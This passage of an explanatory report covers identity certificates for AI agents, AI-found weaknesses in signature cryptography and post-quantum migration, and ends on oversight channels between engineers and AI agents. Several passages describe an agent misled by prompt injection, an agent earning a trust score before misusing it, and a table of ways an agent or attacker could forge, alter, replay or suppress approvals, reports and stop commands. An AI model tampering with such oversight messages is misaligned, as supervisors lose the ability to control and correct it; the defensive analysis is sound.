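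Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a job interview was fake has to admit to job-hunting to report it. Segal has no information that this caused a delay at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such reports.

### Proposed standards

In a March 2026 survey by HID Global, which sells identity products, 16% of enterprises said they already issue certificates to agents. Standards for what those certificates should contain are at an earlier stage.

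The most established piece is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards, published in 2020. It lets a program swap a user's token for one that names both the user and the program acting for them. The new token can grant narrower access, but the standard doesn't require that. The token can also list earlier programs in a chain, though under the standard, services must base their decision only on the user and the program making the current request. Token Exchange covers much of Maria's case, although its designers were not thinking of AI agents.

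The OpenID Foundation and NIST have both published papers on identity for AI agents, though neither paper is a standard. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the standard behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The paper argues that existing login standards work reasonably well for agents within one organisation and less well for chains of agents that cross several. It also recommends that agents act openly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that proposed a demonstration project on agent identity and asked for comments.

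The most detailed design, *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), has the least official standing. It proposes certificates made for agents, which would last an hour by default and could list the tools an agent may use and the amount it may spend. An agent could pass on part of its authority to another, with a recommended limit of five steps in the chain, and revoking one agent's certificate would revoke those of every agent below it. Public logs would record each certificate, as Certificate Transparency does for websites.

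Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF. Sharif, who works for CyberSecAI, submitted this one in April as an individual, without the backing of an IETF working group, and that version expired on 10 October. The draft shows signs of being early work, since one passage requires a second agent's permissions to be strictly narrower than the first agent's, while another allows them to be equal. The spending rule compares each helper's limit only with that of the agent that appointed it, so an agent with a limit of £1,200 could appoint two helpers with £1,200 each. To cap their combined spending, the bank would have to count all their payments against a single total.

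Older software might also accept a certificate without enforcing its spending limit, because the draft recommends marking the limit as "non-critical". Under the ordinary certificate standard, software may ignore a non-critical field it doesn't recognise. The draft says services should refuse access if they can't read the limits, but older programs may not implement that rule.

### What a certificate leaves out

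Even a certificate that lists what an agent may do doesn't show that the agent will behave well. Sharif tries to address this with a trust score from 0 to 100, which rises by up to 2 points after a successful task, falls by 10 to 25 when the agent breaks a rule, and declines over time if nobody reports good behaviour. The draft limits how much any one service can change the score. But an agent could still earn a high score through months of harmless work and then misuse it, much as Jia Tan contributed useful fixes to XZ before adding a backdoor.

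The certificate may not even identify the model correctly. It has a field for the model's name and version, but the draft calls an operator's own statement "trivially falsifiable". It prefers proof from special-purpose hardware, but researchers have shown how to forge that proof on some machines. A correctly identified model can still act badly if it receives bad instructions, and an agent with a valid credential can still stray from its task.

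Sharif puts prompt injection itself out of scope, saying the system provides "identity and trust, not model safety". Short-lived certificates limit how long a misled agent can cause harm, but an agent misled by a malicious web page one minute after receiving a one-hour certificate can keep using it for the remaining 59 minutes unless somebody notices and revokes it.

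## Have AI models weakened the mathematics behind digital signatures?

While testing unreleased AI models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. Neither company has said which methods are weaker than people thought, or by how much, but several well-informed people believe a very common type of signature is among them. Website certificates, software updates and agents' grants all depend on signatures, so a serious flaw could undermine all three at once.

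### MD5 and Flame

An algorithm can stay in use for years after researchers show that it is weak, as happened with MD5, a hash once common in digital signatures. A signature on one file is also valid for any other file with the same digest, so a hash is safe for signing only if nobody can find two such files. In August 2004, the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues published pairs of inputs with the same MD5 digest. The inputs were meaningless data, and many organisations went on using MD5.

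In December 2008, seven researchers used the weakness in MD5 to forge a CA certificate. They prepared two certificates with the same digest, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a CA. RapidSSL, a CA that still used MD5, signed the harmless one, and the signature was also valid for the other. The computation took a day or two on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. All the common browsers would have accepted the forged certificate, so the researchers gave it an expiry date in the past to prevent misuse. At the time, the internet research company Netcraft found that about 14% of website certificates had MD5 signatures.

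RapidSSL stopped using MD5 almost immediately, but a Microsoft licensing service kept issuing certificates with it. The makers of Flame exploited this to forge a Microsoft signature, which let their spying program pass as a Windows update. Researchers discovered Flame in 2012, eight years after Wang's team published the first pairs. Marc Stevens, one of the seven researchers from 2008, later found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the technique, so somebody had evidently been doing similar research in secret.

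### What it means to break a signature

Breaking a signature scheme means producing a valid signature on a message that the key's owner never signed, without the private key. The most complete break is working out the private key from the public one, because the attacker can then sign anything. Schneier (2026) notes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that cryptographers also call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody could use the weakness against a real system.

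The strength of a signature scheme is usually measured by its security level. A scheme has 128 bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Nobody has proved that a faster attack on today's common signature schemes is impossible, so the discovery of one can suddenly lower their security level, even if the software and keys stay the same.

P-256 is an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The private key is a random number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* that results from adding a fixed point *G* to itself *d* times:

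*Q* = *d* × *G*

A computer can use repeated doubling to get from *d* to *Q* in only a few hundred additions. Getting back from *Q* to *d* is much harder. The best publicly known general attack takes about 2^128 steps, which is roughly the square root of the number of possible values of *d* (about 2^256).

Halving the exponent would divide the work by about 18 billion billion, from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The table assumes a computing cluster that performs a trillion steps per second.

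| Steps needed | Time on one cluster | Time on a million clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 billion billion years | 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | 38,000 years | 2 weeks |
| 2^64 | 7 months | 18 seconds |

These figures only illustrate the scale. Nobody has published an estimate of how much weaker any elliptic curve has become. In the second row, an attack that needed only 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster than the best one known but still useless in practice, so the word "broken" can mislead.

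### HAWK, July 2026

The first public AI result concerned HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the next day.

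The result had no practical effect because nobody had deployed HAWK. New signature schemes often fail during review, which is meant to find their flaws. The result is more significant for how little effort it took, since one person using a model found in less than three days of work what specialists had missed for two years.

### RSA-260 and RSA-896

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports the factoring of two test numbers that the company RSA Laboratories published as challenges. Factoring here means recovering the two primes behind an RSA key. RSA-260 has 260 decimal digits, or 862 bits, and RSA-896 has 896 bits.

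Most RSA keys in use today have at least 2,048 bits. A 2,048-bit key is a little over twice as long as RSA-896, but the work of factoring grows far faster than the length. The standard formula for the number field sieve, the fastest published factoring method for ordinary computers, gives roughly 2^82 steps for 896 bits and 2^117 for 2,048 bits. Factoring the larger key would therefore take about 2^35, or 34 billion, times as much work.

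By the same formula, RSA-896 is about seven times as hard to factor as RSA-250, the 829-bit number that held the record from 2020. Factoring RSA-250 took some 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines. More computing power and better programming could account for an advance of that size without any new mathematics, so the factorisations are weak evidence that 2,048-bit keys are in danger.

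### The lattice papers, 30 November 2026

Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist quantum computers, which could in principle break RSA and elliptic curves. Two of the US post-quantum standards, ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys, rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these standards use lattices with hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position can then be extremely hard. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys shorter and calculations faster.

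Anthropic's papers describe a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company produced the papers with unreleased Claude models and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November.

The attack is "quasi-polynomial", which describes how the number of steps it needs grows with the problem's size, *n*. If the number of steps grows like 2^*n*, doubling *n* squares it. In a simple quasi-polynomial case, it grows like *n* raised to the power log2(*n*), so going from *n* = 256 to *n* = 512 raises it only from 2^64 to 2^81, instead of from 2^256 to 2^512. For large enough *n*, a scheme with such an attack gains much less security from increasing *n* than its designers expected.

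The attack is far too slow to break the actual standards. The exponent in Anthropic's formula also contains a term that grows with the number of components in the lattice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-DSA and ML-KEM. Earlier attacks need far less computation, and even those are well out of reach. The speed-up appears only when *n* is extremely large, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, but the standards keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security.

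The review group, a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, expects others to improve the attack soon. It doesn't know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break. It also mentions a separate, slightly faster attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and builds on an OpenAI result in theoretical computer science.

Anthropic told the group that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Three of its other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker less to exploit. The group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve keys with far fewer operations than the new attack needs.

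### What the companies and agencies disclosed, 2 to 5 December 2026

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In its press release, the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) noted that officials had not said current encryption was broken.

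The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster transition. On 3 December, after assessing the results Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the NSA had been referring to their discoveries. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says that researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always existed, so no software patch will remove them. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

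The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) notes that the NSA's press release named no affected algorithm. The companies' statement doesn't name one either, and it doesn't specify what resources an attack would take or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

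A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected. The companies reportedly had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is a journalist's account of private conversations. It is consistent with the joint statement, since a real mathematical weakness can still take too much computing power to exploit.

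### Are 256-bit elliptic curves affected?

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, drew the most influential inference from the NSA's technical advisory. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The argument has four main parts:

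- The advisory tells organisations to look for any elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two larger ones. That puts P-256 and its popular rival Curve25519 on the list of concerns.
- It doesn't single out RSA, and it accepts RSA or P-384 for root certificates as a temporary measure.
- It also lists pairing-based cryptography, a specialised family that mostly uses curves of about the same strength as P-256.
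- It accepts a combination of Curve25519 and ML-KEM that the NSA had previously advised against, which suggests that the agency is in a hurry.

Valsorda also infers that the attack works on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a major threat without large quantum computers, and the agencies mentioned no progress in building them.

Ryan Hurst at first read the same list more cautiously. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he objects that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory would probably have named them even if nobody had found a new attack. He thought the urgency might only reflect how long governments take to replace equipment.

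That objection considerably weakens Valsorda's first two points, but other evidence has appeared since. Schneier heard from a source described only as reliable that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense of the word. The Hacker News reports that Mozilla understands there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system with ordinary computers, although nobody has shared the discovery with Mozilla. Chrome announced its 2027 rule against P-256 CA keys, and Hurst later connected the rule with an undisclosed advance in codebreaking.

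Chrome's decision is probably the best evidence, because Google is one of the companies that VandeHei says talked to the NSA, and earlier NSA guidance doesn't explain why Chrome would suddenly drop P-256. But Chrome's announcement doesn't mention the discoveries. Schneier's source can't be checked, and the people drawing these inferences were reading one another's posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the conclusion independently. P-256 is probably affected, but the evidence is much too weak to show whether an attack would take 2^120 steps or 2^70.

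RSA is probably in better condition than elliptic-curve cryptography. The computer scientist Steve Bellovin argues in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI has made no progress on factoring. Preferring RSA would reverse the agency's 2005 advice to move from RSA to elliptic curves. According to posts quoted by Tsai in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had been briefed and initially told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack reports in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) that Prince then withdrew this advice and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

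### What a practical break would do

If an attacker could affordably compute private keys from the public keys that appear in every certificate, they could forge signatures without stealing anything. A hardware security module wouldn't help, because the attacker would compute the key elsewhere. The owner's records would show no break-in or unusual requests.

The same was true of Estonia's identity cards and eMudhra's tiny keys, but replacing those keys with properly generated ones of the same type solved the problem. A new key of the same type wouldn't help if the mathematics of the curve had failed.

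| Whose signature is forged | What the attacker could do | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A CA's | Make a certificate for any website | The attacker has to get between the visitor and the site |
| A software publisher's | Present malware as a genuine update | The attacker has to deliver the file to the victim |
| An identity provider's | Log in as any of its users | The provider has no record of the login, which an alert service might notice |
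| A passkey's | Log in as one user of one site | The attacker first needs the public key, which the site doesn't publish |

A bank couldn't protect itself by choosing a certificate with a stronger key, because the attacker needs only one accepted CA with a weak key. Valsorda likewise argues that login and signing systems in general become safe only once they no longer trust any vulnerable anchor.

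Certificate Transparency might not expose the forgeries either, because most logs sign their receipts with P-256. An attacker who could also forge those receipts could get a browser to accept a false certificate that never appeared in a log.

Passkeys have the advantage that a bank stores only their public keys, which are normally useless to a thief. Many passkeys use P-256, so if someone found a weakness only in smaller elliptic curves, including P-256, a thief who broke into the bank could work out the private keys from the stolen public ones. Many identity providers sign with RSA, so the same weakness would not let anyone forge their signed statements.

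Who was at risk first would depend on the cost of breaking each key. If it took two weeks on a million clusters, nobody would spend that on one person's passkey, but a hostile government might spend it on a certificate authority or the maker of an operating system. Valsorda suggests that the agencies may have meant this by "immediate and widespread", since an attack that only a few organisations could afford would not yet be widespread.

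### Should the findings stay secret?

The case for secrecy is that defenders need time. Any attacker could use a published method immediately, while billions of devices still accepted the old signatures. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also fear China could steal the companies' work. The joint statement says the companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

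Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel was writing mainly about the lattice papers, which Anthropic gave to independent cryptographers two weeks before publication. When the papers came out, the review group had an assessment ready that outsiders could check. No independent group has published an assessment of the weaknesses the two companies announced on 5 December.

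In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) claims that the people who understand the problem are sworn to secrecy, and objects that everyone else has to work from hints. He notes that NIST's statement names no algorithm and seems to address only the published lattice work. He fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems down.

Events in the first days gave him some support. Otto's report of 2 December linked the NSA's advisory to the lattice papers, but the companies ruled out that connection three days later. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and they describe the week's official messages as seemingly mixed. On 5 December, a US official felt the need to tell them that people didn't have to hoard food.

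Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it had found them earlier and kept them secret to exploit them, disclosing them then could have avoided the rush. He offers no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say.

Keeping the method secret is easier to justify than keeping the algorithm's name secret. A foreign intelligence service can read the NSA's list and Chrome's announcement at least as well as Valsorda can, so it has probably already guessed which algorithm is affected, while a hospital's IT department may not have. But an official confirmation would show rivals that looking for an attack was sure to succeed, and an estimate of the resources the attack requires would show them how much they could hope to improve on the published methods.

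People also disagree about whether the research should continue. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial AI users can do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

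Schneier expects a halt to help for "a few months", until open models catch up, which is close to the NCSC's estimate of four to six months. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and Flame's makers developed their own technique while academics were publishing theirs, so a third group could well be working on the same problem. If so, a pause would delay defenders in learning about further weaknesses but might not delay attackers.

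The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI companies to share more, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. This would help settle a disagreement about the post-quantum replacements. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's advice because these algorithms are newer and less studied, which could make them more vulnerable to AI. Valsorda takes the lattice papers as reassurance that the companies have attacked ML-DSA and ML-KEM and found nothing worse. This is reassuring only if the companies tried hard, and they haven't disclosed their effort.

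## How quickly can weakened signatures be replaced?

Most websites can move to stronger signatures within a few months because their certificates expire soon anyway. Replacing keys built into hardware takes years. The delay is dangerous only if a signature forged later would still be useful.

### Eavesdropping and forgery

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it once someone breaks the encryption. Medical records sent in 2026 may still be sensitive in 2046, so their encryption has to change long before anyone can break it. Login signatures don't have to change as early, because a forger has to sign the site's fresh random number while the connection is open. Someone who learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2030 can't use them to log in to a bank in 2026, and by 2030 the bank may have stopped accepting P-256.

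Engineers therefore upgraded encryption before signatures. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network use a post-quantum method to agree on encryption keys. Those connections still rely on older signatures to prove which site the visitor has reached.

Long-lived keys are the exception, and Let's Encrypt names root CAs, code signing and identity systems as the most valuable targets. Suppose a manufacturer builds a public key into a heating controller that will run until 2045. If somebody works out the private key in 2035, the controller will install their updates as if they came from the manufacturer. Signed contracts are similarly vulnerable, since a forger could write a new one in 2035 and date it 2026. An independent time stamp made with a stronger key would expose the false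 date.

The later deadline for forgery was also based on the assumption that nobody could break these signatures without a large quantum computer. If the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 let ordinary computers break them, the deadline has already passed for anyone who can afford the attack. Mozilla cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, quoted in *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), think well-funded states might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets.

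### The new dates

Official timetables had been unhurried. NIST's draft guidance would discourage P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, and the European Union planned to move high-risk systems by the end of 2030. Google and Cloudflare had both chosen 2029. The Hacker News collected the dates that companies announced in the days after the NSA's warning:

| Organisation | What it plans | When |
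|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | Offer quantum-resistant certificates | Early February 2027 |
| Chrome | Refuse CA keys that use P-256 | 15 March 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | Become fully post-quantum | 2027, brought forward from 2029 |
| Mozilla | Move Firefox away from P-256 | No date |

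Some of these plans are firmer than others. Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) calls February an aim and says the timing also depends on browser makers. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare wants to be ready to issue new certificates by the end of March. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), says Mozilla is replacing parts of Firefox that use P-256 and working with the CAs to find alternatives. Anthropic and OpenAI say their own move had been several years away.

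Chrome's date is the only one that forces other organisations to act. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) explains that from 15 March, visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google advises replacing the affected certificates with ones from CAs that follow the NSA's older rules, which means P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. This is an interim step because P-384 relies on the same kind of mathematics as P-256. It adds a margin of safety, but a general method for breaking elliptic curves would break both.

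### How much of the web depends on P-256?

Hurst downloaded the certificates of every CA that Chrome trusts for websites and found 340 with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners. He then used the Certificate Transparency logs to count the website certificates that depend on them, which made up about 23% of all unexpired certificates. Chrome's figure is about 25%.

The burden falls almost entirely on three owners. Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, accounts for 15.2 of the 23 percentage points, Sectigo for 5.8 and SSL.com for 2.0. The other five owners together account for less than 0.1. These are shares of certificates, not weighted by how much traffic each site gets. Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, says the CA chose P-256 because its signatures are smaller and faster to check. A larger curve seemed to offer no advantage, since a quantum computer would break both.

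Chrome's rule covers root and intermediate CAs but not the key in a site's own certificate, which is often P-256. AsiaOne quotes Avesta Hojjati of the security company Netwrix as saying that just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Starting with the CAs is sensible because a broken CA key endangers every site, not just one. But the sites' own keys will also have to change, and Google encourages operators to replace them now.

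### Why most sites will change at a renewal

Google announced the rule on 3 December, 102 days before it takes effect. A 90-day certificate issued that day expires on 3 March, so its owner will need a new one before the deadline anyway. If the CA has switched to a stronger key by then, the site's software collects the new certificate automatically. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire in time.

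The CAs have less time than their customers. A 90-day certificate issued under a P-256 key after 15 December would still be valid on 15 March, and Chrome would reject it. Automatic tools usually renew about a month early, which gives the CAs some extra time. Sites whose staff install certificates by hand are most at risk. A 200-day certificate bought on 1 December runs until 19 June, and its owner may not hear about the problem until the site's own customers report the warning.

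Shorter certificate lifetimes will make later changes quicker. *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the CA's default will fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027. Renewal software must also be updated, because it chooses the type of key to request. Let's Encrypt has asked developers to make their software request 384-bit elliptic-curve keys by default and support its new certificates. *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) describes the work on Certbot, a free renewal tool that protects nearly 50 million domains.

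### The size problem

Moving to a larger elliptic curve is easy because the signatures stay small. Post-quantum signatures are much bigger, and a single connection carries several. Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) counts five signatures and two public keys in a typical one:

- The server signs the opening exchange with its own key.
- The CA's signature is on the site's certificate, and the root's is on the intermediate CA's certificate.
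- Two log receipts each contain a signature.
- The two certificates contain the public keys of the site and the intermediate CA. The browser already has the root's key.

ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller post-quantum methods that NIST has standardised, would make this total about 33 times as large as it is with P-256:

| | One signature | One public key | Five signatures and two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
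| P-256 | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | 448 bytes |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 256 bytes | 256 bytes | 1,792 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 14,724 bytes |

The browser needs all fifteen kilobytes before the page can start to load. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare research in which a meaningful share of connections failed once this data passed 10 kilobytes, and the rest became slower. Firewalls and other equipment between the browser and the server cause some of these failures, because their makers never tested them with such large messages. Post-quantum key agreement had already caused similar problems by making the browser's first message too long for one packet.

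### How Merkle Tree Certificates work

Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of the extra data by moving the CA's signature out of the connection. They use the same kind of hash tree as Certificate Transparency:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, as it does now. It then adds the site's details and public key to a public log that it runs itself, without signing them individually.
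2. At intervals, the CA signs the top hash of the log's tree. One signature covers every certificate in the tree.
3. The browser maker collects some of these signed top hashes, called landmarks, and sends them to browsers in the background.
4. The site's server receives its certificate with an inclusion proof, the short list of hashes that connects it to a landmark.
5. When a visitor arrives, the browser tells the server which landmarks it has. The server sends the certificate and the proof, and signs the opening exchange with its own key.
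6. The browser computes the top hash from the certificate and the proof, and compares it with the landmark it has stored.

The connection now carries one signature, one public key and one proof. iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構* gives Let's Encrypt's figure of 736 bytes for the proof, which is 23 hashes of 32 bytes, enough for a tree of about eight million certificates. With ML-DSA-44, the total is 2,420 + 1,312 + 736 = 4,468 bytes, less than a third of 14,724. By this count, the total is still about ten times the 448 bytes that P-256 needs, although Let's Encrypt describes the result as smaller than today's connections.

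The design also makes logging part of issuing a certificate. A Merkle Tree Certificate is valid only if it is in the CA's tree, so the browser no longer needs separate log receipts, most of which depend on P-256.

A browser that has been switched off for a few weeks won't have a recent landmark, and a new site needs a certificate before the next one. For these cases the CA also supplies a standalone certificate, which is larger but works immediately. Cloudflare doesn't yet know how often servers will need it. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Reimagined with Merkle Tree Certificates* warns that CAs will have to run two issuance systems side by side.

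Company networks may not need the new design. Their private certificates don't need log receipts, and Feisty Duck expects browsers will soon be able to skip the intermediate certificate too. That would leave two signatures and one key, which total 6,152 bytes with ML-DSA-44. Many networks could tolerate that size.

### What can't change quickly

Secure boot depends on keys that the manufacturer installs, and on some machines part of the check is burned into the chip. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reports that Android 17 adds quantum-resistant signatures to the phone's boot process. Phones with older boot code in permanent memory can't get the same protection from an update. Even replacing a key with another of the same type is slow. Microsoft made new Secure Boot certificates in 2023 because the 2011 ones would begin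 to expire in June 2026, and it was still installing the new ones on customers' PCs in 2026. Both sets use RSA, so a weakness limited to elliptic curves wouldn't affect them.

Embedded devices, such as electricity meters and factory controllers, may run for 20 years and never receive an update. In Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline as researchers narrow the path*, Sharon Goldberg of Cloudflare suggests sending their traffic through quantum-safe tunnels. A newer machine in front of the old device adds stronger encryption and checks who is connecting. This protects messages in transit, but the old device still accepts any update with a valid old signature, so an attacker who gets inside the tunnel can still send it an update with a forged signature.

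Governments usually replace national identity cards only when they expire, which in Estonia is after five years. Estonia repaired many of its cards faster in 2017 because their chips also supported elliptic curves, so cardholders could download new certificates and stop using the faulty RSA keys. A card whose chip supports no post-quantum method could not be repaired this way, and the government would have to print and deliver a new one.

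The internet's naming system, DNS, translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. Signatures on these translations depend on a single root key, which the non-profit ICANN manages. ICANN can't retire an old root key until servers worldwide have the new one. It postponed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018, because too many servers seemed unprepared. It generated the next key in April 2024 and scheduled the change for October 2026, two and a half years later.

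Those root keys all use RSA, but .com, the largest domain ending, has used P-256 signatures since 2023. Post-quantum signatures also suit DNS poorly, because servers normally keep answers within about 1,232 bytes and one ML-DSA-44 signature is almost twice that size.

### Crypto-agility

Crypto-agility means being able to change algorithms without rebuilding a system. 1Password, the password manager company, had designed its systems for this. *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes* (Martin, 2026) describes how the company switched its connections to post-quantum key agreement by changing one setting on its servers and later one component in its apps.

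That change concerned secrecy, and 1Password controls both its servers and its apps. Signatures are harder to replace because other people's software must be able to check them. Cloudflare warned in April that login systems depend on outside suppliers, old equipment and users' devices, and that upgrading them could take years, according to The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026).

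A company also has to know where it uses each algorithm. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an internal AI tool that searches the company's code for cryptography and the components that depend on it.

CAs can replace weakened signatures much faster if they have a tested alternative ready. Hurst found that DigiCert already has 53 intermediate CAs with elliptic-curve keys larger than P-256, and SSL.com has 48. Google Trust Services, which has the most certificates to move, has nine elliptic-curve intermediates, all P-256, so it would have to create new intermediates or fall back on RSA.

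### Being forced back to the old algorithm

Supporting a new algorithm doesn't protect anyone while browsers still accept the old one. Even if a bank installs a post-quantum certificate, a forger who has broken a certificate authority's P-256 key can still impersonate the bank.

The remedy is for the verifier to refuse the old algorithm, as Chrome will for CAs in March. A browser could also remember that a site has promised to use only post-quantum certificates, and refuse anything weaker from then on. That would protect these sites before the whole web is ready, but it wouldn't help on a first visit unless the browser came with a list of them. Refusing old signatures cuts off people whose equipment can't produce new ones, so the makers of payment terminals or medical devices will ask for exceptions.

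Switching to the new methods also carries a risk, because they have had less testing and one of them could fail as HAWK did. A system can guard against this by requiring two signatures, one from an old method and one from a new method, so that a forger has to break both. A P-256 signature adds only 64 bytes to an ML-DSA-44 one. The protection holds only if the verifier requires both signatures, because accepting either one would make the system as weak as the weaker method.

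### Mistakes made in a hurry

Some CAs now have to create new keys over the holidays, when many companies normally forbid changes to important systems because staff are away. A CA that creates a dozen new intermediates before Christmas could make a mistake like eMudhra's, which would leave its customers worse off than with P-256. Testing each new public key for known weaknesses before signing a certificate for it takes minutes.

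A failed change can also discourage people from trying again, as Microsoft's 2021 outage did with its login keys.

Cloudflare and Chrome took a safer approach in their trial of Merkle Tree Certificates. For every experimental certificate, Cloudflare also published an ordinary one from a CA that Chrome already trusted, and Chrome's servers checked that the two agreed before sending the landmarks to browsers. If the new system had issued a certificate to the wrong site, this check would have blocked it.

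## What would make an oversight channel trustworthy?

An oversight channel, which carries messages between people and the AI agents they supervise, needs more than sound cryptography. Stronger signatures will help protect the messages, but a supervisor with an unbreakable key can still approve the wrong action or never learn that an alarm failed to arrive.

### How messages can go wrong

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's databases and an engineer supervises it. The engineer sends the agent instructions, such as to delete test data more than a year old. The engineer also approves or refuses the agent's riskier steps, reads reports and logs to see what it has done, and can send a stop command. An outside attacker could interfere with any of these messages, and so could the agent if it has enough access.

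| | Instruction | Approval | Report or log | Stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | The agent works for an impostor | An action goes ahead that nobody approved | The engineer believes a false account | Useful work halts |
| Altered | The agent deletes the wrong data | Permission for one folder becomes permission for ten | A failed test looks like a pass | The wrong agent stops |
| Replayed | A finished job runs again | One approval covers a second deletion | Last week's good results hide today's fault | The agent halts again after a restart |
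| Delayed | The agent follows outdated orders | The approval arrives after the data has changed | The engineer learns of a problem too late | Damage continues in the meantime |
| Suppressed | The agent never learns of a new limit | Work waits | The problem stays hidden | The agent carries on |

A lost approval usually causes a delay, while a forged one may lead to the destruction of data that nobody can restore. For stop commands, a lost message is normally more dangerous than a forged one. The software should therefore treat a missing reply as a refusal when the agent asks for approval, and it needs some way to stop the agent even if the stop command never arrives.

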